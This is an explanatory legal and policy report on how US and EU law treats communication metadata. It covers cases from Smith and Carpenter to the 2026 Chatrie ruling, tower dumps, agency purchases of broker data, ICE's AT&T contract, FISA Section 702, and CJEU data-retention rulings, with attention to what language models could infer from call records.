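The Wiretap Act defines content as any information "concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Read literally, that might cover the packet sizes from which Weiss and colleagues reconstructed a chatbot's sentences. But the Ninth Circuit read the definition more narrowly in 2014, in a case about web addresses that Facebook and the games company Zynga had passed to advertisers. It took content to mean the message somebody intended to convey, not the data the system generates in sending it. On that reading, packet sizes would remain metadata even if a model could recover every word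 from them.

### The challenge to bulk collection

The NSA's phone programme relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Officials argued that everyone's call records were relevant because analysts needed a complete set to find unknown connections.

In December 2013, two federal judges reached opposite conclusions about the programme within two weeks of each other. Richard Leon, in Washington, thought it was probably unconstitutional because a database holding five years of almost everyone's call records was too different from the pen register used on one robbery suspect in *Smith*. William Pauley, in New York, followed *Smith* and dismissed the lawsuit in which Felten had submitted his declaration.

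The appeals court in New York reversed Pauley's decision in *ACLU v. Clapper* (May 2015) on statutory grounds. It held that Congress had never authorised the programme, because the records of an entire country could not count as "relevant". The judges accepted that metadata can be very revealing, giving the example of a call to a hotline, but did not decide whether collecting it was a search.

Congress settled the immediate dispute a month later with the USA Freedom Act. Under the Act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request them using a specific term, such as a suspect's number, and could go no more than two hops from it. The legal authority for this programme expired in 2020. That year, the Ninth Circuit found in *United States v. Moalin* that the original programme had broken the law and may well have been unconstitutional. But it too left the constitutional question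 undecided, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

### Adding up the pieces

Judge Leon's objection was about quantity, and the Supreme Court had touched on the same problem a year earlier in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had put a GPS tracker on a car and followed it for four weeks. The Court ruled against them because attaching the tracker was a physical trespass. In separate opinions, five of the nine justices also thought such long tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, as the Court recounted in *Chatrie v. United States*, its 2026 decision on phone locations. Justice Samuel Alito argued that people could reasonably assume nobody was tracking all their movements, because following a suspect for weeks had once been so difficult and costly that police rarely did it.

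Those opinions supported the mosaic theory, the view that collecting many individually unprotected facts can amount to a search. For example, tracking a car for three months might require a warrant even if tracking it for three minutes would not (Tokson, 2020, *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*).

A lower court had already applied the theory to the *Jones* tracker in 2010, over the objections of Judge David Sentelle. He argued that a driver has no expectation of privacy at any one moment on a public road, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero" (quoted in a Lawfare defence of the theory). Sentelle was describing legal protection, and a court can, without contradiction, refuse to protect a collection of facts that it would not protect separately, however much the collection reveals. His argument would be wrong as a claim about information,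 because Thees and colleagues' agent could name people only by combining location traces with public records.

### Seven days of location, then two hours

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators of a series of Radio Shack robberies had obtained a suspect's cell tower records without a warrant. The records logged his location an average of 101 times a day. The Court held by five votes to four that getting seven days of such records was a search, and refused to apply the third-party doctrine. It reasoned that location records were far more revealing than the records in *Smith* and *Miller*, and that people did not truly share them, because a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one. Marshall had made essentially the same argument in 1979 about a different kind of record. In dissent, Alito called it "revolutionary" to let a defendant object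 to the search of somebody else's property.

*Carpenter* left open whether police could take less than seven days of records without a warrant. The Supreme Court answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to search its users' location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied data on 19 users without their names. Police chose nine of them and examined two hours of their movements, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

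The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location from a company, even for a short period. The government had argued that two hours of location data reveal little, and that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. The same is true of the call to the cancer clinic in the invented log. The Court did not think that uncertainty mattered, and wrote, "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds." It did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the appeals court.

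*Chatrie* does not extend the same protection to ordinary call logs. The majority repeated *Carpenter*'s contrast between location records and the "limited types of personal information" in *Smith* and *Miller*, and overruled neither *Smith* nor *Miller*. Alito, dissenting again, found the boundary hard to defend. He noted that bank records can show which clinics and churches someone pays, and asked whether police would now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases or Google searches.

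The privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks the third-party doctrine is slowly dying. Writing on TeachPrivacy (2026), he finds three grounds in *Chatrie* for not applying it: the records are an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life, the service that creates them is indispensable, or the user regards them as their own. A phone company's call log only partly meets these grounds. Phones are indispensable, but as Solove observes, so were the landline in *Smith* and the bank account in *Miller*, and the Court applied the doctrine in both cases. A year of calls might count as a chronicle, though a less complete one than a record of every place someone went. The Court described Google's location history as a diary, but few people consult their carrier's logs that way.

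ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) warns that court orders under the Stored Communications Act may no longer always be enough to obtain non-content data. Even where police now need a warrant, the practical effect could be modest. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, after a median review of three minutes.

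### Every phone near a tower

A call detail record includes the cell tower, so it is also a location record, and *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* therefore affect some phone logs directly. A tower dump is a company's list of every phone that connected to a particular tower during a set period. Police use one when they know where a crime happened but not who did it.

Most of the recent rulings treat a tower dump as a search but disagree about whether a warrant can authorise it. In April 2025, Judge Miranda Du of Nevada ruled on a dump that linked Cory Spurlock's phone to the places where he had allegedly committed crimes. According to Court Watch's *Judge Rules Blanket Search of Cell Tower Data Unconstitutional*, she found that police had used a general warrant, an open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids. She still let prosecutors use the evidence. Courts often do this under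 the good-faith exception, which applies when officers reasonably relied on a warrant later found invalid.

Berkman (2026) reports in *‘Cell tower dump’ required a warrant, federal judge rules* that the judge in an armed robbery case agreed that the dump was a search but found the warrants specific enough. Perkins Coie reports in *New Jersey Appellate Court Sets Constitutional Limits on Tower Dump Warrants* that a New Jersey appeals court has also required specific warrants based on probable cause.

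Judge Carlton Reeves of Mississippi went furthest on 5 August 2026, when he ruled that no warrant can make a tower dump constitutional. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) describes the case, an investigation of gang crimes over 14 months. A magistrate judge rejected the government's applications in February 2025. *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* (Cushing, 2026) reports that investigators had seven potential suspects but could not show probable cause that any one of them had committed a particular crime. In June the government submitted a narrower request for 10 to 30 minutes of records at each of six locations, limited to phones that had connected to at least two of the towers.

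Reeves thought the narrower request failed too, because the companies would still have to search everybody's records to find the overlap. The same reasoning could apply to a language model that reads a million people's logs and shows an investigator three names. The model would still have examined all million logs, and reporting only three names would not make an unlawful search lawful.

Reeves's ruling does not bind other courts. Arnold & Porter note that the Eighth Circuit accepted similar evidence of probable cause in 2021, and that district courts still disagree about whether a tower dump is a search. They saw no clear way for the government to appeal, since no warrant had been issued and nobody was on trial. The government appealed anyway on 3 September, according to Yona (2026) in *Feds Swing for (Geo)Fences With Fifth Circuit Appeal for Tower Dump Data*. The Fifth Circuit, which will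 hear the appeal, declared geofence warrants unconstitutional in 2024.

### If a model can infer the words

All these decisions concern where people were. It is harder to decide whether the law should treat a log as content if a model can use it to infer what people said.

The strongest precedent for protecting metadata based on what it reveals is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under lamps, so they pointed a thermal imager at his house from the street. It measured only the heat of the outside walls, and the agents had to infer what was happening inside. The Court held that this was a search and rejected the "novel" idea that "inference insulates a search". It repeated that phrase in *Carpenter* when it rejected the government's argument that cell tower records were too imprecise to matter because each one placed the suspect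 only within a sector of up to four square miles and investigators had to deduce the rest.

By analogy, police should not be able to avoid the rules for wiretaps by collecting a metadata log and having a model infer what was said. If the model were reliable, they would learn the same thing as from a wiretap, but would need only a subpoena rather than probable cause.

The analogy has limits, though. The *Kyllo* majority agreed in a footnote that "an inference is not a search". The agents' conduct was a search because they measured the heat from a home, even though they then had to draw a conclusion from the measurement. So the case can help someone who objects to the police obtaining a log, but not someone who objects only to a model analysing a log that the police already hold lawfully. *Kyllo* also concerned technology "not in general public use", whereas anyone can now use a chatbot to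 analyse a call log.

The factual premise is also weak for most records. Models can often infer a topic or a relationship, but none of the tests of phone metadata has shown a model recovering what two people said. Weiss and colleagues came closer with encrypted chatbot traffic, reconstructing some sentences exactly. A rule that protected metadata only when a model could recover the words would therefore leave the legal status of most call logs unchanged.

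Treating metadata as content because a model can infer what was said would also miss much of what makes it sensitive. A record of a call to a sexual assault hotline is private even if no model can infer any of the conversation. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* offer a better argument for protecting such records, because the Court protected location data for what it reveals about a person's life without classifying it as content.

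### Three objections

Police have always drawn inferences from records they could lawfully obtain. When Patrick Fitzgerald compared phone bills in the World Trade Center case, he did by hand what an agent might do today, and nobody suggests that he needed a warrant to analyze them. The usual reply is that the effort involved used to limit how many people the police could examine. Landau and Vargas Leon estimate that a simple computer command could now do in seconds what took Fitzgerald months of evenings, and Alito relied on a similar change in *Jones*. This change is a good reason to worry about searches of whole populations, but a weaker reason to shield a single suspect's phone bill, which a detective could always have read in an afternoon.

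A rule that depends on current software would also be unstable. The same week of calls might be unprotected one year and protected the next because somebody published a better method, as Creţu and colleagues did for identifying phone users. A police officer applying for records could hardly be expected to know which method was best. But ignoring future software also has a drawback, because investigators can keep a log and analyse it again years later. The *Kyllo* majority wanted its rule to take account of more sophisticated systems already in development.

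The legal scholar Orin Kerr has pressed the remaining objection, that courts cannot say when a mosaic begins. Before *Jones*, courts judged each step of an investigation separately. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2012) explains that judging the steps together would require courts to decide how long surveillance can last, which methods count towards the total, and whether to combine the work of different agencies. For example, if police collected ten days of call records, stopped for a month, and then followed the caller for an afternoon, it is not obvious whether that would be one mosaic, two or none. Kerr has also asked whether, if enough metadata can become content, a small enough amount of content should become metadata.

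In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains a proposal he made with three colleagues to measure how much a program can infer as it receives more records, and to draw the legal line where its accuracy jumps. In the research they drew on, programs became much better at identifying a person's partner after five days of phone data. Their guesses about ethnicity improved sharply after about five weeks and again after 28 weeks.

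These results show that duration matters, but they do not establish a single cutoff. A five-day limit would be too long to protect the identity of someone's partner, and far shorter than needed to protect their ethnicity. A judge would still have to choose which trait to protect and what level of accuracy is too high, and a better program could change every cutoff.

The Court raised similar difficulties in *Chatrie* when it refused to allow a warrant-free period for location data. It asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the morning's records and then request the afternoon's, leaving a half-hour gap between them. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* (2026) suggests that the decision may effectively end the mosaic theory. That seems right for location data, since even a short record is now protected, regardless of what the records reveal together.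 For call logs, *Smith* still leaves each number unprotected, so arguing from the amount of data collected remains one of the few ways to challenge the collection without asking the Court to overrule *Smith*.

### Addresses inside addresses

Both *Smith* and the statutes depend on being able to tell content from metadata. On the old telephone network this was usually easy, because callers dialled a number and then spoke. But a caller who had reached a bank might use the keys used for dialling to enter an account number, which is part of the message.

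Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Susan Landau and Stephanie Pell argued in *It's Too Complicated* (2016) that the distinction between content and metadata no longer holds on the internet. Internet communications travel in layers, like a letter inside several envelopes. Each layer has its own address, and the equipment that handles one layer treats everything inside it as data to be delivered.

The same address can be content at one point in an email's journey and metadata at another. Suppose Laura Webb emails her brother through a mail company. Her message goes inside an envelope with his email address, and that goes inside another with the numerical address of the mail company's server. Her internet provider needs only the outer address to deliver the packet, so to the provider her brother's email address is content, just like the words "Mum is ill". The mail company opens the outer envelope and uses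 the brother's address to deliver the message, so to the mail company that address is metadata.

This also undermines the third-party doctrine. Smith knew he was giving a number to the phone company, because he dialled it. Laura doesn't choose the server's numerical address, probably never sees it, and may not know which companies handle her message, so it is hard to say that she voluntarily gave each of them the information they could read.

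Landau and Vargas Leon likewise conclude that the distinction between content and metadata has disappeared in internet communications. That may be too strong, since an email's text is still clearly content, unlike its size. But the disputed cases include domain names, full web addresses and the arguments of an agent's tool calls, which are some of the most informative records that language models have worked with. The Pen Register Act covers "routing" and "addressing" information but excludes content, so a court has to classify each field before it can decide what the police must prove.

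## How do United States agencies obtain communication records and analyse them with AI?

The rules on warrants and subpoenas apply when an agency orders a company to hand over records. Agencies can also buy data from brokers, pay a phone company to search its own archive, or collect communications as foreign intelligence. In most of these cases, no judge reviews whether the agency should get a particular person's records. Far more is public about these methods than about the AI that agencies use to analyse the data.

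### Buying records from brokers

The Stored Communications Act bars phone and internet providers from voluntarily giving their customers' records to the government, but it generally leaves data brokers free to sell the government data gathered from apps and advertising networks. Agencies also argue that they need no warrant to buy records, because *Carpenter*'s warrant requirement covers only records that the government forces a company to produce.

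Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, published in July 2026, lists several known military purchases of data. US Special Operations Command bought location data from apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency received smartphone location data, some from inside the United States. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day. In some cases the data included people's browsing history and the contents of their communications.

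Only the traffic database consists mainly of communication metadata. An app's location file records where a phone was but not whom its owner contacted, so it is closer to dossier data that an agency could link to a call log.

The Department of Homeland Security announced in 2024 that it was ending its contracts for bulk phone location data, but the ACLU points to reports that it has started buying again. 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool That Tracks Locations* describes a purchase by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of the department. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of surveillance, told the site that an inspector general had found the department's earlier purchases illegal.

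### ICE's contract with AT&T

ICE also pays AT&T for "access to raw data and analytical services", according to a restricted agency document. 404 Media obtained the document through a freedom of information request, and Cox (2026) published it on 19 November in *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records*. AT&T's analysts are to put the company's data "into a suitable format" for ICE's criminal investigators and make sure the investigators interpret it correctly. The data will support "a wide range" of investigations, but ICE blacked out the list of them.

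Bot Mutiny's *ICE Pays AT&T for Raw Data and Analysts, 404 Media Reports* (2026) adds that ICE recorded higher demand for the data in fiscal year 2025 and expected a "further significant increase". HigherGov's *70CMSD25C00000005* (2025), a public contract record, shows that ICE awarded the work without competition in September 2025. The agency initially committed $2.1 million and could spend up to $11.3 million by August 2030.

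The passages that Cox and Bot Mutiny quote describe work by human analysts and do not mention AI. They are good evidence that ICE pays for analysis of call records, but not that a language model does any of it.

AT&T told 404 Media that it provides data only under valid legal orders. Experts pointed out that an administrative subpoena is enough, and ICE can issue one without asking a judge. AT&T also said the law requires it to answer lawful demands. That requirement would explain why it hands over records, but not why it sells its analysts' time. ICE did not reply to 404 Media. It had earlier told the *Financial Times* that there was "nothing new here" and that law enforcement has long used new technology to fight crime.

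### The older Hemisphere programme

AT&T has done similar work before, under a programme called Hemisphere. Starting in 2007, its staff searched call records for drug investigators and other police. In a letter to the attorney general, Wyden (2023) wrote that the records went back to 1987 and that AT&T added four billion a day. That is about 13 a day for every person in the United States, so one call probably creates several records. The archive also included customers of other phone companies, because AT&T carries calls for those companies.

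An investigator could get the records of a target and of everyone the target had been in contact with. AT&T could also look for other phones the target was using, including a replacement for a discarded one. It probably did so by comparing calling patterns, since people who change phones tend to keep calling the same contacts. If so, police were paying for inferences from contact patterns long before language models existed.

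Officials had doubts about the programme from the start. The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program* (2025) describes an inspector general's report on the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), one of the programme's main users. The DEA's lawyers began a review in 2007 but never reached a conclusion. The FBI suspended its use of the programme in August 2010, then resumed it with limits on what agents could request. A DEA lawyer later drafted an analysis that found the programme lawful, but the agency never finalised it.

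The Justice Department publicly defended Hemisphere as no different from sending subpoenas to individual phone companies. Both relied on subpoenas, but Hemisphere returned records in hours instead of months, covered many companies' customers at once and included contacts of contacts. The DEA also hid Hemisphere from courts. When a case was heading for trial, agents would send an ordinary subpoena so that the evidence appeared to come from that subpoena.

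The White House drug policy office gave Wyden a paper describing regular audits to keep the service "strictly limited to counternarcotics investigations", but officials at the regional office that ran the contract told his staff that searches did not have to concern drugs.

After *The New York Times* exposed Hemisphere in 2013, the program continued under the name Data Analytical Services. The Biden administration told Wyden's office in September 2024 that it had stopped funding the program. ICE's contract a year later was for "AT&T Data Analytics and Support Services", which Wyden calls "a zombie version" of Hemisphere. Cox writes only that the two appear to be related.

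ICE's service has the same supplier as the older one, involves the same kind of work and has nearly the same name. ICE may never have stopped using the service, because it recorded higher demand in the 2025 fiscal year, most of which came before the new contract. But the detailed list of what AT&T's analysts can do comes from older documents, so ICE's version may differ. It may also be larger, because ICE alone could spend nearly twice as much in five years as the White House drug office gave in grants for the older service between 2009 and 2022. Those grants came to about $6.2 million, though other agencies also paid for the service.

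Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told 404 Media that the data probably include locations. If they do, a subpoena may not be enough after *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

### The Pentagon's agreements and the dispute with Anthropic

The military has gone further than ICE in openly acquiring language models. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The announcement is not proof that anyone has used these systems on Americans' records.

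Anthropic was not on the list, although its model Claude was already running on classified systems. Its contract had prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use". The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that a contract does not need to bar mass surveillance of Americans because law and policy already do.

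Anthropic's chief executive replied that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could turn these scattered records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Anthropic's argument is strong on this point, because a promise to follow the law would not stop the Pentagon from analysing the records it buys if it considers the purchases lawful and does not count them as surveillance.

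That use seems to have been central to the dispute. According to a press account quoted in Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*, the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk commercial data such as locations and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, objects that this material also contains Americans' communications.

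When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" to shut it out of defence work. Lawfare reports that OpenAI announced an agreement hours later and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had been rushed. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that the wording covers surveillance that is "deliberate" or done "intentionally", whereas agencies usually describe Americans' data in a bulk purchase as incidental.

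Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two designations, which rest on different statutes, in separate courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reports that on 13 October the company requested a rehearing. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

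### What could a language model do with purchased data?

Agencies joined purchased data to other records well before they had language models. Just Security's article on commercial data describes intelligence agencies combining location, browsing and financial data to work out people's routines and associates. ICE has used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to find links between people across government and commercial databases. In March 2026, Bang and Gallagher reported in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that the use of AI to analyse purchased data was growing.

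The article's more alarming examples are possibilities, such as an analyst asking a language model who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views or is likely to join a protest against ICE. The evidence that models could answer such questions comes from studies of people's writing, such as Lermen and colleagues' matching of Hacker News posts to LinkedIn profiles. A location file or traffic log contains much less for a model to interpret. Even with phone records and many other files, the models tested on KierstonBench did poorly at naming the participants in a simulated protest.

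A wrong answer could still put somebody on a watchlist or lead an officer to visit them. Just Security notes that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a real threat more than for pursuing a false one. Such an analyst has good reason to act on weak leads, even if the model's output includes an accurate measure of its uncertainty.

### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans

Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. A special court approves the general procedures each year but does not choose the targets. When a target talks to an American, the agencies collect that conversation too, and the FBI can later search for the American's communications without a warrant. Because the collection includes content, an analyst can often read what people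 said instead of inferring it from metadata.

Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs intelligence work, allows even broader collection abroad without court supervision. Under one programme, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, the second of the July 2026 articles, examines how language models could weaken three rules that protect Americans who appear in this material.

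| Rule | How it works | What a language model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Agencies delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official approves a reason to keep it | Write reasons faster than an official can properly check them |
| Masking | Reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst must request the name | Work out the name from context, with no request on file |
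| Querying | To search for an American, an analyst types a name or other identifier, which the system logs | Find the person by the meaning of their messages, with no identifier typed |

None of these is a documented use. If the surveillance court has considered AI, its analysis is classified. The concern about masking has the most experimental support, because Ko and colleagues' AI agents identified six scientists from redacted interviews.

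The change to querying could also make the public statistics less useful. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches for Americans fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 figure was about a third higher than the previous year's 5,518, an increase the government called slight. If an open-ended question to a model does not count as a search for an American, the number could fall while the FBI reads more Americans' messages.

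### The fight over renewal

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. Collection continues because the court approved another year of it in March, and the law lets an existing approval stay in force until it expires. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the approval expires on 17 March 2027.

The government says Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). In November, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA warned Congress that delay would put lives at risk. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a similar warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers.

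These are good arguments for keeping the programme, but most critics in Congress want to change how agencies search its database. The 60% figure does not show how much intelligence would be lost if the FBI needed a warrant to search the database for an American. Two arguments defend warrantless searches more directly. Lawfare explains that a search collects nothing new, because the government already holds the data lawfully. The Senate Republican Leader cites searches for Americans that gave diplomats information about hostages abroad. A hostage is not a suspect, so the FBI might struggle to show probable cause unless Congress made an exception for victims.

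Critics reply that the FBI has misused its access. The surveillance court called the bureau's violations "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors. On 12 November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders not to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) argues that supporters of a warrant requirement will have more leverage in the new Congress. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress begins, while Wyden opposes doing so without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include a renewal.

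The same coalition wants Congress to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The libertarian Cato Institute also argues that AI makes it more important to close this "data broker loophole". The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned many such purchases, passed the House in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. The broader Government Surveillance Reform Act was still pending in July 2026.

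A ban that covered only data bought without legal process would not end ICE's arrangement with AT&T, because AT&T already requires a subpoena. The warrant that the coalition wants for Section 702 searches would protect only Americans, so an agency could still search the same database for foreigners without one.

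## How does European law treat traffic data and inferred facts?

European Union law protects call records more strongly than American law. Under the American third-party doctrine, a dialled number usually loses constitutional protection once the caller has given it to the phone company. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires phone companies to keep both the number and the conversation confidential. Most of a call log counts as traffic data under the directive, meaning data that a company processes to convey a communication or bill for it. Companies must erase or anonymise this data once they no longer need it, unless the customer has agreed to another use or a national law requires them to keep it.

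The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decides how far such national laws can go. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what companies may infer from the records.

Suppose Laura Webb, the invented caller whose mother has breast cancer, lives in Dublin and is healthy herself. A language model processes a year of her call records, including several calls to a cancer clinic, and estimates a 70% chance that she has breast cancer. European law treats this guess differently depending on who kept the records, who ran the model and what they do with the result.

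### "Taken as a whole"

A 2006 directive made phone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic and location data, but not the content of their communications, for six months to two years in case the police needed it to investigate serious crime. The CJEU struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

According to the CJEU's press release, the records directly show whom a person contacted, by what means, when, from where and how often. Panopticon's *Interfering with the fundamental rights of practically the entire European population* quotes the central passage, in which the Court held that the data, "taken as a whole, may allow very precise conclusions to be drawn" about people's habits, homes, movements, activities and relationships. Because the directive applied to almost everybody, including people with no connection to any crime, the Court found that it went far beyond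 what was necessary.

The judges cited no experiment for this. The Stanford telephone study, published two years later, supports their claim for inferences about partners and home cities, but its most private inferences were never confirmed. A conclusion can also be precise and wrong, as Laura's case shows. The Court's second concern does not depend on accuracy. It suggested that people might communicate less freely if they knew companies were keeping their records, in a passage reproduced in *Davis & Ors v SSHD*, an English case about similar powers.

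The Court still gave content more protection than metadata. In EU law, a government can limit a fundamental right for a good enough reason but can never destroy its "essence", and the judges thought the directive left the essence of privacy intact because it did not involve storing what people said. No test of phone metadata has come close to recovering conversations, but if a model could do so reliably, that reasoning would no longer hold, and perhaps not even national security could justify storing everyone's call records.

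### How much data is too much?

In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the CJEU applied the same reasoning to national laws. Governments could no longer order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. They could order retention only to fight serious crime, and only if it was targeted, for example at certain people or places. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) explains that a court or independent body must also review police requests for the data, and that the police must tell the people affected once doing so would no longer harm the investigation.

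A later case addressed where to draw the line between a few records and too many, which is also a problem for the American mosaic theory. Estonian prosecutors had used phone records to convict a woman of thefts. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the CJEU held that access to traffic or location data that could reveal someone's private life is a serious interference however short the period, because nobody can tell what the records show before looking at them. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about location data in *Chatrie*, but the European rule also covers call logs. The rule is simple to apply, but it can also stop the police from consulting a single day of records in a case of petty theft.

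In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court sorted these rules into a hierarchy. The table includes the Court's 2024 change for IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

| What companies must keep | For national security | For serious crime | For ordinary crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Yes, for a limited time during a genuine threat | No | No |
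| Traffic and location data on selected people or places | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone's IP addresses | Yes | Yes, for a limited time | Since 2024, if stored separately from other data |
| Names and other basic identity data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The national security exception can be very wide in practice. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) cites a scholar who accuses France of "creatively exploiting" it, because French authorities have continuously asserted a national security threat since 1994. France's highest courts accepted the approach.

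### Can a model search everyone's records?

The 2020 ruling also set conditions for automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data. A government can order companies to do this analysis only for national security and for a limited time. The government must publish general information about the analysis, and a court or independent body must be able to review the decision. The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, they cannot rest solely on sensitive data, and a person must check every match.

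The criteria must also be set in advance, which excludes self-learning systems. If an analyst asks a language model who looks dangerous, nobody has set out the criteria it will apply, even if the model stopped learning before the search. The government could probably comply more easily by using a model to write a fixed search rule that officials then examine.

Checking every match would take a lot of work when the target is rare. In the earlier example of a test for a rare trait, officials would have to review 10,089 files to find 90 true cases, and they might start approving matches without much thought. Mildebrath and González Vidal suggest that a future EU law could set standards for human review that guard against this base-rate problem.

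None of this would allow searching Irish call logs to find sick people. The police could ask for Laura's log for a murder inquiry, but the guess about her health would have to be strictly necessary to that inquiry.

### The 2024 ruling on keeping datasets apart

The second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling (2024) concerned Hadopi, a French authority that pursued illegal file sharing. Copyright owners' organisations collected the IP addresses of people sharing films or music. Hadopi obtained the matching names from internet providers and sent warnings, and it could refer repeat offenders to prosecutors. Because this file sharing was not serious crime, the scheme would probably have been unlawful under the Court's earlier reasoning.

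The CJEU allowed it on conditions, which the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) summarizes in *CJEU Case C-470/21 / Judgment* (2024). Providers must store names, IP addresses, and traffic and location data with a "genuinely watertight separation" between them, so that nobody can combine them into a profile while stored. Officials may use the data only to identify a suspect and must not track which websites the person visits. When someone is caught repeatedly, officials need approval from a court or independent body, not from software alone, before they link the person's name to the titles of the shared works. An independent body must also audit the system regularly.

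The condition on titles makes sense because one shared film reveals little, while a list of ten may suggest someone's politics or sexuality. More generally, the Court identified joining datasets as the dangerous step. The linkage experiments support this, since Thees and colleagues' agent could name people only by combining location traces with public registers.

Storing data separately does much less to protect a call log. The Stanford researchers needed only the numbers each volunteer had called and some free business directories. A phone company could store Laura's calls apart from her name and location, but anyone who later received both her name and her list of calls could look up the clinic in a minute in a public directory, which the company cannot keep separate from its records.

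La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) condemns the ruling as a "major U-turn" that permits mass, automated access to the identities behind IP addresses for petty purposes. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* calls it a partial departure from a strict approach. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, M. Rojszczak thinks the Court underestimated how easily authorities could combine data and draw inferences. Joachim Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, defends the ruling and argues that preserving data only after a crime comes to light is not a workable alternative.

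A more practical objection is that the safeguard may not be followed in practice. *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, doubts that internet providers currently keep the datasets apart as the Court requires. It adds that some governments might treat the ruling as approval of their current laws and ignore the separation requirement.

The Court may soon extend the idea. CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises a 3 September opinion on a Belgian law by one of the Court's advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar. He proposed that governments could require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if watertight separation of the data prevented precise conclusions about people's private lives. He found that Belgium's law failed this test, partly because it let companies decide for themselves what to keep and for how long.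 The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when it was published. Matheson's *AG opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms* (2026) warns that Ireland's law could also need more detailed rules on separation.

If the Court agrees, it will be relying on separate storage to protect the records where it helps least. Storing call times apart from cell tower data would make it harder to reconstruct someone's movements, but a year of dialled numbers can reveal a lot even if the company stores them separately.

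### Is a guess personal data?

The retention rulings concern what governments can order companies to do. If Laura's phone company ran the model for its own purposes, the GDPR would also apply, provided the guess is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

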